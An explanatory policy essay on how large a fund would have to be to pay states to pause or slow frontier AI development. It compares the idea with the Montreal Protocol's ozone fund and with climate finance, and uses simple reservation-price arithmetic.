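# How much would it cost to pay states to hold back from frontier AI?

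## What it means to pay a state for restraint

Paying a state for restraint means giving it money, or something else it values, in return for a promise not to do something it is otherwise free to do. Environmental treaties have worked this way for decades. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries gave up the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and richer members set up a Multilateral Fund that has covered the costs of poorer ones with a few billion dollars. The heads of several AI laboratories now want their field to slow down, which raises the question of whether a similar fund could pay states to hold back from the most advanced AI, and how large it would have to be.

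A country whose companies stop building advanced models loses the income those models would have brought in beyond their cost. That loss could be far smaller or far larger than the amount invested. AI companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so everything the ozone fund has ever spent would cover only a matter of days. But investment is a poor measure of the loss, because a country that stops building the models also stops paying for them. The country would also lose influence over its rivals, which doesn't appear in any company's accounts, and would gain some safety if the technology is dangerous.

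*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the training and research that produce their successors. *Restraint* is a state's verified commitment not to develop frontier AI, or to develop it more slowly, for a stated time. Verification matters because a buyer who cannot check is paying only for a promise. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, points out that developers can hide a training run far more easily than an army can hide a missile silo. The *payee* is the state that receives money to hold back, and the *payer* is a state that contributes to the fund. A *side payment* is money or another benefit that a state receives so that joining an agreement leaves it no worse off.

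*Present value* expresses a series of future payments as a single sum today, with later payments counting for less. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $10 billion due in a year is worth about $9.5 billion now, and $10 billion paid every year forever is worth $10 billion ÷ 0.05, or $200 billion.

### Four things a payer might buy

Suppose that frontier AI would bring a state $10 billion a year, net of costs, forever. The number is invented to illustrate how much the price of restraint depends on what the state gives up.

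A permanent ban would cost the state the whole $200 billion. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper on how such agreements should end, notes that some writers want certain levels of AI capability never to exist. Proposals for a halt with no end date are more common. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose one that would last until researchers can make AI much smarter than humans safe, potentially decades. It would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which is less than some near-frontier models of 2025 needed, and require approval for runs above 10²². For the state being paid, such a halt would be nearly a permanent ban, since thirty years of lost income already come to $154 billion of the $200 billion.

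A pause of fixed length is much cheaper. Five years would cost the same state $43 billion, provided that it can then return to the position it would have reached without the pause. Payers may get less than five years of restraint, because Finke warns that developers who expect the limits to lapse could spend the time preparing a burst of work for the day after. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for going further. The proposal includes a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, so a payer would be unwise to hand over the full sum at the start.

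*Pacing* is the word used in 2026 for deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Under pacing, companies keep training models but take adequate time to make them safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they do. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Delaying the example's income by one or two years costs between $9.5 billion and $19 billion. An agreement that negotiators call a pause may turn out to be pacing if it only caps computing power, because, as Finke observes, better data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained under the cap. Scher and colleagues would close that gap by restricting research as well, which means the state being paid gives up more.

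The remaining possibility is that a state behind the frontier promises not to enter. Such a state gives up only a chance of future income. If it has one chance in ten of ever earning the $10 billion a year, a permanent promise costs it $20 billion in expectation, and less if it can rent other countries' models. The promise may still be worth a lot to the payers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that under a pact between the United States and China without global enforcement, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

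These sums assume that the income from AI stays flat, which few people expect. If the $10 billion grew by 3% a year, the five-year pause would cost $46 billion, only slightly more than before, but the permanent ban would cost $500 billion. Disagreement about AI's long-run value therefore matters much more for a ban than for a short pause.

### When a payee accepts

A payee gives up two things. Its *economic loss*, L, is the income it forgoes because of restraint, as a present value. Its *strategic loss*, S, is the money equivalent of the security and influence it gives up relative to its rivals. Against these stands its *risk benefit*, R: what the payee itself gains because the agreement makes an AI catastrophe less likely. It accepts a payment T only if

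T ≥ L + S − R.

The right-hand side is the payee's *reservation price*, the smallest payment at which it prefers restraint to its best alternative. The payers have a limit too. Their *willingness to pay*, W, is the most they would give for the restraint they are buying, and it shrinks if they doubt that the payees will comply. With several payees, a deal exists only if

(L₁ + S₁ − R₁) + (L₂ + S₂ − R₂) + … ≤ W.

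This sum counts a state's price as zero if it is negative. Such a state will join without payment, but that doesn't mean it will pay the others.

A state with L = $100 billion, S = $50 billion and R = $30 billion has a price of $120 billion. If the payers are willing to pay up to $200 billion, any payment between $120 billion and $200 billion leaves both sides better off, and bargaining determines the amount. If a second state has a price of $100 billion, paying both would cost $220 billion. That is more than the payers will pay, so the deal fails, although they could afford either state alone. But if the first state's restraint is of little use while the second races ahead, the payers may be willing to pay almost nothing for it alone.

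In the second example L and S are unchanged, but R is $180 billion. The price is now minus $30 billion, so the state needs no payment. The only difference between the two examples could be how much the government thinks the agreement would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Suppose it would value avoiding a catastrophe at $18 trillion. If it thinks the agreement cuts the risk by one percentage point, R is $180 billion. If it thinks the cut is a sixth of that, R is $30 billion. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, so a one-point cut is not an extravagant assumption, though a given treaty might not achieve it. Finke cites nuclear weapons as a precedent, because governments that believed strongly in the danger accepted international inspections that they might otherwise have found expensive or an affront to their sovereignty.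 Persuading a government that the risk is real might make a very large payment unnecessary.

### The option of staying outside

Both examples compare an agreement with no agreement. A state deciding whether to sign may do better by carrying on while the others hold back. Its price then changes for two reasons.

The first concerns R. If the others will hold back anyway, the state gets most of the added safety whether or not it signs, so only the extra safety from its own signature counts towards R. Strategic loss, S, rises because a state that stays out may overtake everyone who stopped. Anthropic gives this as the reason the temptation to cheat on a pause is so strong: "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead." Suppose that $160 billion of the $180 billion in safety would come without the state's signature, leaving R at $20 billion, and that the chance to overtake raises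 S from $50 billion to $90 billion. The state that would have joined for nothing now wants $170 billion.

| Case ($ billion, invented figures) | L | S | R | Reservation price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees a modest danger; otherwise no agreement | 100 | 50 | 30 | 120 |
| Sees a grave danger; otherwise no agreement | 100 | 50 | 180 | −30 (joins unpaid) |
| Sees a grave danger; others hold back anyway | 100 | 90 | 20 | 170 |

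How far R falls depends on which state stays outside the treaty. A small country with a weak AI industry adds little to the danger by carrying on, so it gets nearly all the safety without joining. The United States or China could not count on that, since much of the danger would remain if either ignored the treaty. The treaty's terms also matter. If it takes effect only once every important state has signed, an important state that stays outside prevents any agreement, and the comparison returns to the second row. Sanctions on outsiders also lower the price by making it worse to stay outside.

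### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

Anthropic's June essay argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and the company expected to use that option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Within days, OpenAI called for an international body that could slow development when needed (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). Some doubted Anthropic's motive. The company had filed for a stock-market listing the week before, and in February it had dropped its pledge never to train a model without assured safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). In July, more than 1,200 laboratory employees asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026). On 12 September, Amodei published the essay on pacing, and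 by that evening Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had endorsed it (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). What they endorsed was fairly narrow, because Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, a lead that Finke puts at around seven months. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

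Governments have moved less. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September and agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and an AI dialogue to begin in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The dialogue is meant to share methods of testing models and set up the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Just before the summit, Campbell (2026) had judged in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but narrower cooperation was possible, which proved correct. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two leaders did agree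 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reported the US Treasury Secretary's view that American laboratories must keep their lead, and in the same week the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. None of these reported terms commits either country to develop frontier AI more slowly.

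### What treaty proposals offer in compensation

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their halt would forgo useful AI capabilities, surrender the American lead and impose losses on industry and financial markets. They name no sum for inducements. They suggest offering reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which are *payments in kind*, or compensation other than cash. For states that still hold out, they suggest sanctions. They expect governments to want to join once they understand the danger, so in the terms of the acceptance rule, R would be the main reason to join.

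Finke, who assumes an agreement between China and the members of NATO, does not give a figure for compensation either. In Finke's scenario, material penalties for breaking the agreement would be minor, and a state would comply mainly to protect its reputation. Finke suggests quantifying the problem by treating the main states as rational actors with measurable beliefs about AI's risks, its benefits and their own chances of developing it first, which is close to estimating L, S and R. But Finke then weighs the considerations in words. Amodei's plan combines talks with China and continued controls on chip exports, which suggests that access to chips, an obvious form of compensation, would not be on offer.

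Two treaty proposals and an essay are only part of the literature, and they were written by people who already consider the danger high. A government that does not share their view of R could not use these offers to work out how much its signature is worth.

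## What the ozone fund paid for, and why so little was enough

The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund paid for developing countries to give up CFCs, the best-known ozone-destroying chemicals, and later several related families of chemicals. It priced this restraint factory by factory, and the total was very small by the standards of international finance.

### The sums

Donor governments pledge money to the Multilateral Fund, its Executive Committee approves projects, and the Fund disburses the money, often years later. The Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* gives a total for each stage.

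| 1991 to 2025 | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged | $5.14 billion | $147 million |
| Approved | $4.49 billion | $128 million |
| Disbursed | $3.90 billion | $111 million |

By June 2026 the Multilateral Fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries, at an average of about $425,000 each, or about $4.5 billion in total. The Fund's listed budgets for each three-year period since 1991 add up to $6.2 billion, but that sum counts some money twice because unspent money is carried over into the next period's budget.

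The contributions were tiny relative to the donors' economies. If the donors' combined GDP averaged $30 trillion a year over the period, a deliberately low guess, their pledges came to about $5 per million dollars of GDP, or 0.0005%.

Even so, donors have become reluctant. In Kigali in November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. Only $360 million of this is new money, and the other $335 million is carried over. During the talks, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that the treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23–1.69 billion. The full package covers 41–57% of that, and the new money alone covers 21–29%.

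The fund has raised less new money for this three-year period than for any other since 1994. The panel's report, TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), lists new contributions of between $400 million and $526 million for each of the eleven earlier periods. The fall is steeper after inflation. *Ambitious Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund for Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (Dreyfus, Wei and colleagues, 2023) values the $455 million of 1994 at close to $1 billion in 2023 dollars, so donors are now giving little more than a third of what they gave then.

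The panel may have overstated the need. *Summary of the 48th meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (Sollberger, Chasek and Laurens, 2026) records two doubts that donors raised in July. The panel had assumed that all 19 developing countries still outside the treaty's latest amendment would ratify it by 2029, and it conceded to Japan that this was optimistic. It told the United States that it had calculated the required cuts from each country's treaty baseline, not its current consumption. But the panel's revised estimate in November was only about 4% lower, a reduction far smaller than the gap between the estimate and the package. An AI fund could not count on donors to pay in full just because the sum was small and the fund had a good record.

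### Paying for the switch

The Fund pays the *incremental cost* of compliance, the extra cost of doing the same thing in a permitted way. Capri, a manufacturer in Harare, Zimbabwe, made refrigerators on one production line and chest freezers on another. Both lines used HFC-134a, a refrigerant that does not harm the ozone layer but is a powerful greenhouse gas. The United Nations Development Programme's *Conversion from HFC-134a to Isobutane in the manufacture of domestic refrigerators* (2023) describes a plan to switch both lines to isobutane, which does much less harm to the climate. The project had a budget of $726,954 from the Fund, France and the Programme.

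The money was for a new refrigerant store, changes to the two lines, safety measures and staff training. It also covered some of the higher running costs of using the new refrigerant. These *incremental operating costs* made up $163,428 of the $253,088 in the 2023 budget. In return, Zimbabwe would use about 14.5 tonnes less HFC-134a a year, and Capri would keep making refrigerators and freezers.

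Suppose instead that the treaty had banned refrigerators. If Capri earned a profit of $500,000 a year (an invented figure), closing for good would cost its owners $10 million in present value at a 5% discount rate. That is about fourteen times the cost of switching refrigerants, before counting workers' lost wages or the food that would spoil because people could no longer buy a refrigerator. In the acceptance rule, the economic loss L is therefore $0.7 million if Capri switches and more than $10 million if it closes. The Fund could afford to pay 144 countries because it only ever had to cover the cost of switching.

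Governments wrote this limit into the rules. The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* covers patents, new equipment, retraining, research to adapt a technology to local conditions, and raw materials, with recurring costs allowed only for a transition period. Applicants must choose the most cost-effective option, and the Fund takes into account any savings from the new technology. Companies bear some of the cost themselves. The Fund does not pay for the foreign-owned share of a factory, so TEAP deducts 15% from its estimates for manufacturing. When Walton, a large refrigerator maker in Bangladesh, switched to isobutane, it matched the project's funding with its own money, according to The Financial Express.

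One entry on the list comes closer to paying a country to stop. The Fund can compensate for chemical plants that close early or stand idle, if no converted or new plant replaces them. But this covers only existing plants. A working paper published by the Ozone Secretariat pointed out that demand in developing countries was growing very fast, and that without the treaty their manufacturers would have expanded existing plants or built new ones. The list has no entry for the profits they would have made from that growth.

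For frontier AI, the largest cost would be one that the ozone fund's rules left out. A state that holds back could keep its data centres, engineers and existing models, but it would give up the income from models that nobody has built yet. A fund that followed the ozone rules would pay to retrain some researchers and put idle chips to other uses, and would leave most of the loss uncompensated.

### What the payers got

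The chemicals that developing countries gave up also warm the climate, and the Multilateral Fund estimates that giving them up avoided emissions equal to 51.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1995 and 2021. At $40 a tonne, a common price for the damage, avoiding those emissions was worth about $2 trillion. The Fund puts its own cost at $0.07 a tonne.

The division is correct if the cost is the $3.6 billion that Dreyfus and colleagues say the Fund had disbursed by 2023. They put total contributions by then at $4.4 billion, which would make the cost about $0.09 a tonne. UNDP's *Past Successes and Future Opportunities*, a review of the agency's own share of the work, provides a separate check: the agency's projects cost $829.6 million and avoided 6.48 billion tonnes, or $0.13 a tonne.

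The tonnage is less certain than the money. The page on which the Fund claims 51.1 billion tonnes also lists 2.2 billion tonnes for 1991 to 2021, without explaining the difference. The smaller figure may count one year's use of the chemicals at its old level, while the larger one may add up the use avoided in every year. With the smaller figure, the cost rises to about $1.60 a tonne and the benefit falls to $88 billion, still 24 times what the Fund had spent. The calculation also makes the cost look lower by leaving out what companies and governments spent themselves, and by crediting the Fund with every avoided tonne, although some factories would have changed over anyway once their suppliers and export markets did.

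On the other hand, the $2 trillion leaves out the benefit of protecting the ozone layer, which was the purpose of the treaty. UNDP cites an estimate that the whole treaty will prevent 1.6 million skin cancer deaths in the United States alone, among people born between 1890 and 2100. The benefit would still far exceed the cost after any reasonable correction.

Payers therefore bought the outcome at what it cost the sellers, which was a small fraction of what it was worth to the world. On the Fund's larger estimate, the payers could have paid five hundred times as much and still come out ahead. A gap that wide normally leaves room for hard bargaining, but the sellers got almost none of the surplus because the incremental-cost rule barred them from asking for more. Most were also too small to threaten the whole agreement by refusing, and they needed the ozone layer as much as the donors did,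 so their own risk benefit R was positive. A state whose refusal would wreck an AI agreement, such as the United States or China, could bargain up from its reservation price for a share of what the payers stood to gain.

The cost per tonne of protecting the ozone layer is also rising as the easier work is completed. Dreyfus and colleagues expected the phase-out of HCFCs, the chemicals that first replaced CFCs, to cost $1.02 a tonne in 2024–2026, about fifteen times the Fund's historical average.

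### Why the price was low

UNDP's review lists reasons for the treaty's success. The agency ran nearly 2,500 of the projects, so it is not a neutral judge, but most of the reasons it gives concern the chemicals and the treaty's terms.

Substitutes mattered most, because without them the Fund would have had no switch to pay for. According to UNDP, companies in industrialised countries developed alternatives to CFCs, which sceptics had called irreplaceable, and developing countries began using a new technique almost every year between 1991 and 1996. The big chemical producers gave up what UNDP calls a very lucrative business, but they could sell the replacements, so they had a reason to support the treaty. The substitutes didn't have to be perfect. Several turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, so governments added HFCs to the treaty in 2016, and the Fund is now paying factories such as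 Capri's to switch again.

For AI, the corresponding condition is that a state could get most of what it wants from frontier models by permitted means, perhaps from existing models or specialised systems that do one job. The companies that build frontier models would also need something profitable to sell in the meantime. If the permitted systems do nearly everything the forbidden ones would, L is close to an incremental cost. The more the value of AI depends on the capabilities the agreement rules out, the closer L comes to the cost of banning refrigerators.

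The industry was also small, at least in the countries that received the money. Refrigeration is a large business, but the chemicals were one input among many, and changing them altered little else about the product. All of Zimbabwe used about 190 tonnes of HFCs in 2017. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that the Fund has approved first-stage plans for cutting HFCs in 91 countries for a total of $174.5 million, an average of less than $2 million per country. A comparable AI bargain would require that the countries being paid lose little relative to the payers' budgets. This could hold for a country with no frontier developer and little prospect of one. But where AI investment supports the stock market and the growth figures, the government would be giving up a large part of its economic plans.

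No government thought that giving up CFCs would leave it weaker than its rivals. Strategic loss, S, was close to zero, so a payee had only its costs to consider. The treaty also made exceptions for uses that were hard to replace. According to TEAP, after developing countries phase out HCFCs in 2030, they may still use small amounts for servicing existing cooling and fire-fighting equipment, for some burn treatments, and as a solvent in making rocket engines. The ozone layer can tolerate a few tonnes of solvent, but an AI agreement could not safely exempt military research in the same way, because one secret programme might produce the model the agreement was meant to prevent. The price would stay low only if a state believed that holding back left it no weaker relative to its rivals, either because they held back too or because frontier models turned out to matter little for military power.

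The treaty banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined, and UNDP credits this ban with the speed at which 197 parties ratified the treaty. A developing country that refused to sign risked losing its supply and would get no help with the alternatives, while one that signed could keep buying the old chemicals as it converted its factories. Governments still use trade restrictions this way. Sollberger and colleagues report that in 2025 governments suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs with other members, the first such suspension in the treaty's history. Developing countries also got a grace period, during which they could increase their use of the chemicals before any limits applied. This cost the donors no money and made signing easier.

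An AI treaty would need something that members can withhold and outsiders cannot make for themselves, and advanced chips are the obvious candidate. Threatening to withhold chips works only if signing restores access to them. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so China would lose less by refusing to sign than a country that can now buy freely. Trade limits would also do little to a state that makes its own chips or controls the supply.

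UNDP's list doesn't mention that outsiders could detect cheating, which mattered for enforcement. After instruments detected unexpected emissions of CFC-11, which should have been out of use, the Executive Committee cut agreed funding by $252.7 million under a revised agreement with China, Dreyfus and colleagues report. It could do this because it had approved the money in advance but not yet paid all of it. Atmospheric evidence has limits, though. Measured emissions of HFC-23, an industrial by-product, don't match what countries report, and governments at the November meeting responded by asking for more analysis and voluntary data-sharing, according to the Ozone Secretariat. A training run leaves no such trace in the air, so payers would need other evidence of cheating, and they would have to hold back enough money that losing it would deter cheating.

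## What climate finance shows about the largest fund states will fill

Climate finance is money that helps developing countries cut their greenhouse gas emissions and cope with a warmer climate. It is the largest attempt by one group of states to pay another for a global benefit. In 2024 it came to $136.7 billion, more than a thousand times the ozone fund's average yearly payout. But most of that was loans and investments, which developing countries will have to repay or pay returns on. Rich countries have also promised much less for the next few years.

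Figures quoted for climate finance range from $12 billion to $3.2 trillion a year because people use the term for four different things. *Need* is an estimate of what the work would cost. A *target* is a sum governments have jointly agreed to aim for. A *pledge* is what a single government promises to spend, and *delivery* is the money governments, banks and investors provide.

### From need to delivery

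The *Second report on the determination of the needs of developing country Parties* (2024), by the UN climate convention's Standing Committee on Finance, gives the latest UN figure for developing countries' climate needs. It adds up the costs that 98 of these countries gave in their national climate plans. The total is $5.0–6.9 trillion, or $455–584 billion a year, nearly all of it for the years up to 2030.

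This is closer to a collection of requests than to an estimate. The plans listed 5,760 needs, and fewer than half had a price. Countries used their own methods and often didn't separate a project's full cost from its incremental cost, which was all the ozone fund would pay. The total also depends on which documents the committee reads. In another set of reports to the UN, 55 countries put their needs at $30–32 trillion. An AI fund that asked states to name their own price for restraint would get answers at least as unreliable, since each state would have a reason to exaggerate.

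The Independent High-Level Expert Group on Climate Finance's *Delivering an integrated climate finance agenda* (2025) gives a much larger estimate of $3.2 trillion a year by 2035 for all developing countries except China. The group thinks these countries could raise about 60% of this themselves. The remaining $1.3 trillion would have to come from abroad, roughly half of it from private investors. The total is large partly because it includes development goals as well as climate goals. I4CE's *From headline trillions to actual millions*, an analysis of such estimates, says the group's previous report took an unusually broad view.

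Governments set two climate finance targets at the UN climate conference in Baku in 2024. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that tracks climate finance, developed countries are to take the lead in providing at least $300 billion a year by 2035. The second target calls on "all actors" to raise at least $1.3 trillion a year from all sources by 2035. No government is therefore responsible for the larger sum, and governments did not set each country's share of the smaller one. Brazil, which chaired the 2025 conference, published a list of measures in November 2026 that could raise $1.27–1.41 trillion. In the World Resources Institute's *STATEMENT* (2026), the institute's Gaia Larsen called the target achievable, but only with swift reforms to nearly every channel of finance.

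Developed countries have delivered much less. The $136.7 billion for 2024 comes from the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026), and the OECD will not have figures for 2025 before 2027. The total includes $30.5 billion of private investment that public money helped to attract. The public money included $68.5 billion in loans and $29.7 billion in grants, according to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*. The remaining $8 billion was export credits and smaller items such as public purchases of shares.

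Some reports use a far larger figure. Thwaites (2026) notes in *Five Things to Watch on Climate Finance at COP31* that global climate finance reached $2 trillion in 2024. But 85% of that was domestic, according to Climate Policy Initiative's *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (2026). The $2 trillion includes, for example, a Chinese company's spending on a solar farm in China, which involves no payment from one state to another.

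### What a loan is worth to the country that receives it

A loan compensates a country only to the extent that its terms are better than the country could get elsewhere. Suppose a government borrows $100 million for twenty years at 2% interest and repays it in equal annual instalments of $6.1 million. At a discount rate of 5%, those instalments are worth $76 million today. The *grant equivalent*, the part of the loan that amounts to a gift, is the difference:

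grant equivalent = face value − present value of repayments = $100 million − $76 million = $24 million.

If the interest rate were 5%, the repayments would be worth $100 million, so the gift would be zero. The right discount rate is roughly the interest rate the government would pay to borrow elsewhere, so the same loan is worth more to a country with poor credit. For a government that would otherwise pay 8%, the gift is $40 million in the 2% loan and $21 million in the 5% loan.

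The OECD counts loans at face value. Eurodad, a network that campaigns on debt, criticises this practice in *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans* because it ignores repayment. Eurodad also points out that loans make up 90% of the money from development banks and other multilateral bodies, and that only about a quarter of those loans are *concessional*, meaning on better terms than the market offers. About three-quarters of loans made directly by governments are concessional, according to Argus Media's *Rich nations beat $100bn climate finance goal in 2023-4* (2026). These shares imply that about $25 billion of the $68.5 billion in loans was concessional and $43 billion was not.

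The table applies the example to these sums. It assumes that concessional loans charge 2% and the others 5%, all over twenty years.

| Climate finance in 2024, $ billion | Face value | Gift, if the country could borrow at 5% | Gift, if it could borrow at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Concessional loans | 25 | 6 | 10 |
| Other public loans | 43 | 0 | 9 |
| Export credits and other public money | 8 | 0 | 0 |
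| Private investment | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **137** | **36** | **49** |

On these assumptions, the gift in climate finance was worth $36 billion to $49 billion, or between a quarter and a little over a third of the headline figure. Counting private investment as zero is a simplification. Investors expect to earn their money back, but a country may still gain from a project that nobody would have built without public support.

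The payment T in the acceptance rule has to be a grant equivalent. A $100 billion loan would not compensate a state that would lose $100 billion by holding back from frontier AI. On the terms in the example, the loan would have to be more than $400 billion.

The headline figure also overstates what the payers gave up. The OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2024* explains that development banks use their members' contributions to raise more money on the capital markets. The OECD credits developed countries with their share of the resulting loans, although much of that money never passes through a national budget.

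### Commitments in 2026

Most rich countries' multi-year climate-finance pledges ran out in 2025. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, found that public pledges for the coming years amount to $11.7 billion a year, down from around $40 billion. Only five countries have made new multi-year pledges, and the United Kingdom is the only major donor among them. The United States has withdrawn from international climate efforts altogether. Experts who spoke to Gabbatiss blamed the fall in pledges on wars, tight budgets and the rise of the far right.

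Spending may fall by less than pledges, because Germany, France and Japan have not yet said what they will give and the calculation counts them as giving nothing. But earlier pledges predicted spending fairly well. Governments provided $43.9 billion in direct public finance in 2024, which was close to what they had promised and already 12% less than the year before. Total climate finance still rose in 2024 because private investment and development bank lending grew.

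Donors have also been refilling the Global Environment Facility, which funds work on biodiversity, pollution and land as well as climate. Its ninth round of contributions has reached more than $4.5 billion, according to the facility's *Governments announce additional $200 million to GEF family of funds at COP31*. That is about $1.1 billion a year over the round's four years.

COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, did little to close the gap. Countries agreed on 36 agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, but on finance they mostly agreed to hold more talks. Palmuu (2026), in *Climate finance work programme successfully secured over 2027-2028*, describes two years of workshops and reports on how to deliver the money, and a meeting of ministers on progress towards the Baku targets. Developing countries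 had wanted the talks to focus on the Paris Agreement clause that obliges developed countries to pay, while developed countries wanted to discuss "new contributors", meaning that some developing countries would start paying too.

Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the conference did not settle a proposed target of $120 billion a year for *adaptation*, the work of preparing for a warmer climate. Adaptation received $34.7 billion in 2024. A draft of the final text put the need at $305 billion a year, of which the proposed target would have covered about 40%. Developing countries also failed to get a clear starting point for the promise to triple adaptation finance. *Parties clash over adaptation finance re* (Hong, 2026) reports that they argued they could not plan around the promise without one.

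### Whether an AI fund would meet the same limit

The record of climate finance gives some support to the view that governments will not pay more to slow AI than they pay to protect the climate. Developed countries have a treaty obligation to provide climate finance and have had years to build the banks and funds that distribute it, but they still met their earlier target of $100 billion a year two years late. The 2024 total is less than half of the $300 billion target and about a tenth of the $1.3 trillion that the expert group thinks has to come from abroad. Climate finance grew by 2.9% in 2024 and would have to grow by 7.4% a year to reach $300 billion by 2035.

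One objection is that climate finance is weak evidence about the price of restraint, because it mostly pays for useful things. Between 2016 and 2024, energy projects received about 41% of the money for cutting emissions. A country that accepts a loan for a wind farm gets electricity to sell, so it may gain from the deal even after it repays the loan. A state that holds back from frontier AI gets no such asset.

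But this objection is a reason to expect a smaller AI fund. Banks and investors fund wind farms because they expect to get their money back, and a training run that never happens earns nothing to repay them with. An AI fund would have to make grants, or offer something else of value that the payee could keep. So the comparable figure is the $30 billion or so that governments gave in climate grants, not the $137 billion total.

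Even those grants rarely pay anyone to hold back. The closest item in the expert group's estimate is $350 billion a year for conserving forests, soils, water and wildlife, which includes paying people to leave forests standing. Another $50 billion would help workers and communities that lose out as economies change. Together these are an eighth of the $3.2 trillion. Both figures are estimates of need, and nobody has promised to fund them.

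The main agreement in Antalya failed because of a dispute over restraint on fossil fuels. The European Union wanted the text to mention a transition away from them, and many developing countries refused. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) say in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that some of these countries told the conference's leaders they wanted no signals that would hurt their economies. Chatterjee and Kung write for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, and they blame the EU for the collapse. According to Carbon Brief, the EU, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected a text that was unclear on both fossil fuels and finance. On either account, existing climate finance had not been enough to make fossil fuel producers accept even a general statement about giving up their product, and frontier AI developers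 might be just as reluctant.

A better objection to the ceiling is that governments spend far more when they feel directly threatened. A campaigner quoted in Climate Action Network's *OECD Climate Finance report* (2026) noted that US spending on conflict in the Middle East matched the year's climate grants in two months of 2026. Rich countries could afford to give more for the climate but have chosen not to. If their leaders came to see frontier AI as an immediate danger to their own populations, they might spend more. The grants show what governments have been willing to give for a slow-moving problem, much of it from foreign-aid budgets, not the most they could raise.

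An AI fund could also concentrate its money on fewer states. The OECD's list of developing countries has more than 150 entries, so $29.7 billion in grants averages less than $200 million each. The same sum would give two or three states about $10–15 billion a year each to hold back from frontier AI. But voters who accept aid to poor countries may not accept payments to a wealthy rival. The expert group already leaves China out of its estimate of need.

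A fund's value to a payee also depends on how long the payee expects the money to last. A promise of $30 billion a year for ten years has a present value of $232 billion at a 5% discount rate. If the payee thinks there is a 10% chance each year that the payers stop for good, the promise is worth only $141 billion to it. After the American withdrawal and the lapse of so many pledges in 2025, 10% does not seem too high. Payers could reduce this loss of value by setting money aside in advance, but they would then need a way to recover it if the payee cheated.

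The table converts each sum to dollars a year.

| Fund or flow | $ billion a year | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone fund, average for 1991–2025 | 0.15 | Pledged |
| Global Environment Facility, ninth round | 1.1 | Pledged |
| Public climate finance, rest of the 2020s | 11.7 | Pledged so far |
| Climate grants, 2024 | 29.7 | Delivered |
| Climate finance as a grant equivalent, 2024 | 36–49 | Estimated from delivery |
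| All climate finance from developed countries, 2024 | 136.7 | Delivered, including loans and private money |
| Climate goal led by developed countries, 2035 | 300 | Target |
| Climate goal for all actors and sources, 2035 | 1,300 | Target |

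## What frontier AI is worth to an economy

A government needs some idea of what AI will add to its economy before it can put a price on holding back. Estimates of the gain by around 2030 range from about 1% to 58% of GDP. For the United States, with a GDP of about $31.5 trillion, that is roughly $300 billion to $18 trillion a year. Even the low end is ten times what rich countries gave in climate grants in 2024.

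The estimates differ so much mainly because economists base them on different things, such as the tasks AI can do, the money companies are investing, theories of growth, or share prices. All of them cover the value of AI as a whole, including models that companies already sell, but a state that holds back would lose only the part of that value that depends on models nobody has built yet.

### Counting tasks

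The most cautious estimates add up the savings on tasks that AI could take over. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published the best-known one in 2024. It multiplies four numbers, which appear in the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online comparison of such estimates.

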